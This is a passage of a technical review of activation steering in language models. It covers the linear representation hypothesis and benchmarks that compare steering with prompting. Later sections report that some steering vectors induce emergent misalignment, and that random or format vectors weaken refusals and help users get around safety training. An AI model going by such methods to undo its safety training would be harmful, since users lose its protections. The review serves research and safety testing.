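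If the weekdays are placed on a unit circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where an activation hardly favours any day. A path along the circle avoids the centre but ends at the same point, so it has no advantage for someone who only wants the model to output "Thursday". Following the curve helps when the intermediate values are useful, as with ages. Gupta and colleagues also found that the smooth change for weekdays depends on editing close to the output. When they moved along the curve at layer 2, the model's predictions stayed nearly constant around each day and changed abruptly in between.

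In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) change each activation in a direction and by an amount that depend on its starting value. They report that the best directions for different clusters of examples differ substantially from the single overall vector. Their curved method generally steered better than adding a fixed vector, but the fixed vector did better in a few cases, including one where the goal was to make the model more corrigible.

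*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, tests ten methods on four models and six concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days. It draws random points from each method's direction, subspace or curve and moves the model's activation towards them. A good method for "animals" should make the model mention many different animals and little else. Affine subspaces, which are shifted away from the origin, worked better than single directions or unshifted subspaces. Curves were competitive with the best methods for days and years, the only concepts to which the researchers applied them.

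Most of the advantage of affine subspaces came from the shift, not from the choice of directions. The shift is a single vector, the mean activation of texts about the concept. The benchmark's sampling also disadvantages single directions. According to its general rule, it multiplies the direction by a random number centred on zero, so about half the samples point away from the concept, whereas ordinary steering always pushes towards it. Extra directions may still help a model name a wider range of animals, but the evidence that they improve control over a single attribute is weak.

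### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

By December 2025, 612 papers had used the term "linear representation hypothesis", up from five at the end of 2022. Lee and colleagues, who counted them, complain that many use the hypothesis to justify linear methods without saying what would prove it false. The weak version claims only that some features are represented linearly, so its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature wasn't one of them. New models add to the problem, because a direction found in one model may not exist in its successor.

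Their remedy is to make claims about one feature y in a named model, at a named location, on a named dataset. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and vector b make the average error small enough:

average of ℓ(Wz + b, y) ≤ ε

where ℓ measures the error for one text and ε is the largest acceptable average. A separate claim, that the model uses the feature, requires a specified edit to change the output in the expected way.

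The day of the week counts as linearly represented under this definition. If W has seven rows, one for each day's position on the circle, the largest of the seven readings for any day on the circle is always the right one, so the error is zero. Yet the same survey lists circles among the counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. Both judgments are reasonable, because a linear classifier for each day is different from a single direction for all seven. The result of the test of use also depends on which edit researchers specify. Replacing one position on the circle with another succeeded, but adding one fixed vector for "two days later" would fail.

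The definition makes each claim testable but doesn't settle which one should be called the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers can also redefine a feature after a test fails, as they did when they relabelled the Othello discs. Separate claims about single features also don't explain why linear methods work as often as they do. Lee and colleagues leave this as an open problem, with the frequency of facts in the training data as a partial answer. They also point out that the proofs predict linear structure in the last layer, but experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers and most of the known non-linear representations in the last one.

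Yao and colleagues think a claim must also specify which changes to the activations only change how they are described, such as a change of units. Changing units affects steering vectors and probes in opposite ways. Suppose the steering vector and the probe for an attribute are both (1, 1), and we halve the unit for the first entry of every activation. That entry doubles, so the steering vector becomes (2, 1), and the probe must become (1/2, 1) to give the same output.

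| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector v | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Probe w | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Dot product v · w | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine of the angle between them | 1 | 0.8 |

Adding v raises the reading by the dot product of v and w, which stays at 2. The angle between v and w rises from 0 to about 37 degrees, although the model has not changed. Yao and colleagues conclude that a steering vector and a probe are different kinds of object even when they contain the same numbers.

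The same test shows which part of the argument about weekdays depends on units. If we stretch the first axis of the circle tenfold, the circle becomes a long ellipse, and the angle between the step from Monday to Wednesday and the step from Thursday to Saturday changes from 154 to 173 degrees. The claim that the days form a circle therefore requires a fixed way of measuring distances. But after any such change, the seven days still lie in a plane and the two steps are still different vectors, so no single vector can represent both.

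Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained model has particular weights, so the angles inside it are facts about that model, but they say researchers who want to claim more should check that the angles stay the same when the model is retrained. The problem is more serious in attention blocks, which compare tokens by taking the dot product of two vectors, called a query and a key. If we stretch all the queries along one axis and shrink all the keys along it by the same factor, every dot product stays the same and so does the model's output, but the angles between the keys change. This argument doesn't apply to the residual stream, where most steering takes place.

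## How reliable is steering, and how does it compare with prompting?

Most of the steering results so far are averages over many texts, and an average can hide the texts on which a vector backfires.

### The average and the single input

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested Contrastive Activation Addition on 40 datasets, mostly about the attitudes and personality of AI assistants. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. For each question they measured

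m = (score of the answer with the behaviour) − (score of the other answer)

where the scores are the model's outputs before it converts them into probabilities. They added the vector with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the resulting values of m. They call the slope of this line steerability. If the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely, and they call the question anti-steerable.

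The effect of steering varied widely between questions in every dataset, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. Earlier papers had reported only averages, which hid this variation.

The answer format was part of the cause. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to m because of the behaviour, but also raises the letter A relative to B by 1. Then m rises by 1.5 on questions where A shows the behaviour and falls by 0.5 where B does. The average effect is 0.5, but m moves the wrong way on half the questions.

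Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in the training data, so averaging the differences should cancel a simple preference for A. The bias remained, so it probably comes from how later layers respond to the vector. Some datasets were easier to steer towards A and others towards B. In some datasets, the letter or the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between questions, but in others most of it was unexplained.

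They also computed vectors with an ordinary prompt, then applied them after adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer before the change tended to be easy to steer afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the behaviours, and the average effect was smaller under the new prompts. For several behaviours, the vectors transferred badly. They transferred better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a limitation because people mostly steer a model to make it do something it doesn't normally do.

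Both models are now old, so the exact figures are of historical interest. But the same behaviours tended to be easy to steer in both, with a rank correlation of 0.77, even though the models differ in size, architecture and training data. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the behaviours, or from the datasets meant to represent them.

### Why some behaviours steer more steadily

Braun looked for an explanation in the activations used to compute each steering vector, taking 36 of these behaviour datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The steering vector for a behaviour is the average of 250 differences, and each difference is between the activations for the two answers to one question. The first measure, directional agreement, is the average cosine similarity between these differences and the steering vector.

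If every difference is (1, 0), the agreement is 1. If half are (1, 3) and half are (1, −3), the average is still (1, 0), but each difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, so the agreement is 0.32. With 250 random directions, the agreement would be about 0.06 because each direction contributes a little to the average, so a value near 0.06 would mean no agreement.

The second measure is how well the two groups of activations separate along s. It uses the readings along s for answers with the behaviour (+) and without it (−):

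d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If the readings form two bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies 16% of answers when d′ is 2 and 31% when d′ is 1.

One measure can be high while the other is low. In the first section's example of masculine and feminine words, both pairs differ by (1, 0), so the agreement is perfect, but d′ is only 0.4 because the pairs are far apart. Adding (1, 0) would work perfectly there, but a probe would not.

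Braun found that behaviours with higher agreement steered more reliably, meaning that fewer answers moved the wrong way, and so did behaviours with better separation. The result for agreement makes sense because a steering vector moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction, which is close to the change each question needs only if the differences all point the same way. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where the model represents the behaviour nonlinearly and a single added vector is too simple to approximate it.

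Agreement can be low even when the model represents the behaviour linearly, though. In the example with (1, 3) and (1, −3), the second entry might be the tone of the question, and (1, 0) might be a good direction for the behaviour. A dataset may also mix two behaviours under one name. Agreement also affects the length of the vector. If all the differences had length one, the agreement would equal the length of s, so at a fixed multiplier, steering would add a shorter vector for behaviours with low agreement. That could explain small effects, but it is a weaker explanation for why some answers move the wrong way.

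Braun also computed vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. For the same behaviour, these vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. This is hard to reconcile with one correct direction per behaviour, unless the vectors share a component that produces most of the steering effect.

Tan and colleagues distinguish local linearity from the linear representation hypothesis. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so if steering works on texts similar to the training texts, that supports only local linearity. They read the hypothesis as the stronger claim that one direction works everywhere, so failures on changed prompts can count against it. Such failures aren't conclusive, because the method may have found the wrong direction.

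### From letters to summaries

Choosing between A and B takes one token, but most people want a model to write longer text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and computed each vector from 100 pairs of texts.

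Steering changed the topic, sentiment and reading difficulty of the summaries as intended. Toxicity hardly changed until the steering coefficient reached about 2, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid toxic language, and by then text quality was breaking down. Steering for toxicity also made the summaries more negative, but steering for negative sentiment didn't make them toxic.

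Quality fell substantially in all the models when the coefficient went beyond 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that suited the target, more so with sentiment than with reading difficulty. At higher coefficients, they repeated words associated with the target. This happened at higher coefficients in larger models.

For the Llama model with one billion parameters, news summaries had an average sentiment score of −0.08 with a neutral prompt. Asking for an optimistic summary raised the score to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 with a coefficient of 1 and to 0.79 with a coefficient of 2. Steering could therefore raise sentiment much more than prompting, but only near the strength at which quality begins to suffer. In larger models, prompting matched steering, and prompting had almost no effect on quality at any model size.

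Combining steering with prompting worked best. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, steering alone needed a coefficient of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by 0.5. With a matching prompt, a coefficient of 0.5 was enough, and the summaries were still sound at that strength.

### Ranking the methods on 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a much wider range of targets. Each task used 500 concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini helped produce 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. The goal was to make Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B include the concept in its answers to ordinary requests.

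A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the request and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model can't do well by talking about the bridge and ignoring the question. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that worked best on five requests, and scored it on five others.

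They also measured detection, meaning how often a method scores a text with the concept higher than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The steering scores in the table are averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Steering, Gemma-2-2B | Steering, Gemma-2-9B | Detection, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuned edit to activations (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 | not tested |
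| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Fine-tuning small adapters (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 | not tested |
| Vector trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Prompting scored highest and, as with the summaries, gained more than steering did from a larger model. The difference in means was one of the best methods for detecting concepts, but at steering it scored only about a quarter as much as prompting. Linear probes detected concepts just as well but barely steered the model. The score for fine-tuning all the weights covers only 20 concepts because that method took so much compute.

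Wu and colleagues' method, ReFT-r1, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. It steered more than twice as well as the difference in means, so added vectors can do better than the simple ones. Xenos and colleagues' cleaned vectors, described in the previous section, have since scored 0.84 on AxBench with the larger Gemma, still below prompting's 1.07, although the two tests may differ in their details.

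The sparse autoencoders were at a disadvantage because a language model had written their feature descriptions automatically, and these often named particular words and missed the broader idea. If a feature labelled "baseball" really responds to scores, strengthening it produces text about scores, and the judge gives that text a 0 for baseball. The difference in means avoids this problem because Wu and colleagues computed it from examples of baseball. When they used the labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the autoencoders' detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but their steering didn't improve.

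### Better labels for sparse autoencoders

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) is a reply to AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled the features of sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B with tags that users had given their own posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They measured how often each feature was active in each post, then matched each feature to the tag it predicted best. They discarded rare tags, along with features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

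With these labels, steering with features from several of the sites worked about as well as the LoRA adapters had in AxBench, but prompting still did better. Steering had mostly closed the gap with prompting on the rating for including the concept, so the remaining difference must come largely from fluency or from following the request.

Both AxBench and Jørgensen and Hansen's reply chose a separate steering strength for each concept or feature, although the reply presents this as a departure from AxBench. The reply differs in using 20 requests per feature instead of ten, with repeated splits, which makes the choice of strength less noisy. This probably isn't why the scores rose, because random features with their original labels still did about as badly as in AxBench.

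Part of the gain came from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. The LoRA scores come from AxBench's original concepts, so a fair comparison would require training new adapters for the Stack Exchange tags.

Wu and colleagues began with a concept and needed a way to produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen, in their reply, searched all the features and tags for the pairs that matched best. They show that a sparse autoencoder contains features that steer well and have the effects their labels describe, which is useful to researchers. But someone who needs to control one particular attribute has no guarantee that any of those features represents it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products.

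### Instructions, reasoning and agents

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested steering on tasks closer to practical use, including tasks for agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. It used three open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, all much smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

For instruction following, they computed vectors from questions with and without an added instruction, such as "Answer in lowercase". They asked new questions without the instruction and checked whether the vector could replace it. For tool use, a model had to call the right tool, ask for missing information, or decline if no tool was suitable. The single-turn score below counts cases where the model made the right first decision and then acted correctly once it received what was missing. For safety, the model judged whether an agent's next command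 was safe.

Each cell gives the success rate with a prompt, then with the steering method that did best on that task.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following five format instructions | 95.6%, 39.3% | 90.9%, 28.0% | 89.9%, 34.0% |
| Tool use, single turn with follow-up | 24.5%, 18.3% | 20.8%, 4.0% | 45.3%, 26.5% |
| Tool use, several turns | 9.5%, 10.5% | 4.7%, 7.0% | 1.0%, 1.2% |
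| Mathematics (MATH500) | 79.3%, 84.3% | 52.1%, 51.8% | 47.9%, 51.1% |
| Judging safety | 46.9%, 48.3% | 51.1%, 46.1% | 48.9%, 51.1% |

Steering and prompting differ most clearly in instruction following. Steering could often make a model write in lowercase, but no steering method made any of the models end its answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!". A prompt did this easily. A fixed vector pushes every token in the same way, so it seems poorly suited to an instruction that applies only at the end and requires specific words in a specific order.

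Steering did slightly better than prompting in conversations with several turns of tool use. Out of 600 conversations, its lead was six on Qwen, one on Gemma and 14 on Llama. The Llama lead is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from the best of several methods, chosen after the results were known. All the methods failed on most of these tasks.

The mathematics result is a little more encouraging. Without any control, Qwen solved 81.4% of 280 problems. Prompting lowered this score, while every steering method raised it. But gains on one set of problems didn't reliably carry over to others. None of the methods improved Qwen's score on the 2023 AMC problems, and its best result on the 2024 AIME was a rise from 10% to 26.7%, or five more problems out of 30.

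Steering scored higher than prompting on safety for two of the three models, but random guessing would get 50% of these two-way judgments right. Neither method made the models useful as safety monitors.

### What else changes

Steering can reduce a model's ability even when it produces the intended behaviour. In AxBench, every increase in steering strength made answers follow the request less well, for all the steering methods. In an extreme case from RealControlBench, Cai and colleagues tried to make Llama reason more briefly. A vector from a linear probe shortened its reasoning by 22.8%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt shortened the reasoning more, by 29.6%, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%.

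Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, argue that some of this damage comes from adding the vector at every token. A vector that helps to introduce a topic may disrupt a later, unrelated sentence. They instead train a vector that changes only a few tokens of the prompt, and the model then writes its answer without further intervention. The edit still affects the answer through the attention blocks, much as "Love" minus "Hate" did in GPT-2-XL. They report better AxBench results and less harm to general ability than with vectors added at every token.

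Their method also learns both the direction and the strength. Usually someone has to generate hundreds of answers to find a good strength for each new vector, and claims that steering takes little compute tend to leave out this work.

Steering can also make a model less safe. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026), Cao, Lou and colleagues found that vectors derived from a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful example can make Qwen3.5-27B and other open models behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Ordinary steering vectors are computed from contrast pairs instead, so the result doesn't show that a vector for politeness or brevity would do the same. The harmful behaviour also became less common at high steering strengths, because the text degenerated.

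Vectors that aren't meant to affect a model's safety can also weaken it. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which even random vectors weakened refusals, and another in which vectors meant to enforce a format such as JSON made it easier for users to get around a model's safety training. Anyone who adds a vector for a harmless purpose should therefore repeat the model's safety tests with the vector in place.

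### When a vector is worth using

Steering compares best with prompting in small models, which often follow instructions poorly. In these models, a steering vector can produce a larger change than a prompt, and using both can produce a larger change than either alone for the same loss of quality. Steering also gives finer control over degree than a prompt asking for a "slightly more positive" summary, because its coefficient can take any value. In the summarisation tests, sentiment rose steadily as the coefficient increased.

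A vector may also help when the model interprets the instruction correctly but doesn't follow it, as with Zou and colleagues' contrast vectors on TruthfulQA. The small gains in mathematics may have the same explanation.

Steering may also be harder than prompting for a user to override. A clever message can sometimes make a model disregard its system prompt, whereas an edit to the activations stays in place whatever the user writes. Bao and colleagues report that their prompt-only vectors combine resistance to such attacks with general ability better than vectors added at every token. But the user's text still affects the activations to which the vector is added, so the edit can fail to have its intended effect.

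Steering is useful to researchers whether or not it works better than prompting. Suppose they want to know whether a model uses its representation of being tested. Asking the model to ignore the test only adds more text about tests, so they have to change the representation and see what happens, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Claude.

For most everyday requests, nobody has shown that steering works better than prompting. Prompts do far better at exact formats, at single tool calls with a follow-up, and at shortening reasoning without ruining the answer. They also did better in AxBench at working a chosen concept into an answer. Few of these comparisons include a model with more than ten billion parameters, and none includes a leading commercial model. Prompting improved more than steering as models grew, so its advantage is probably greater in larger models.
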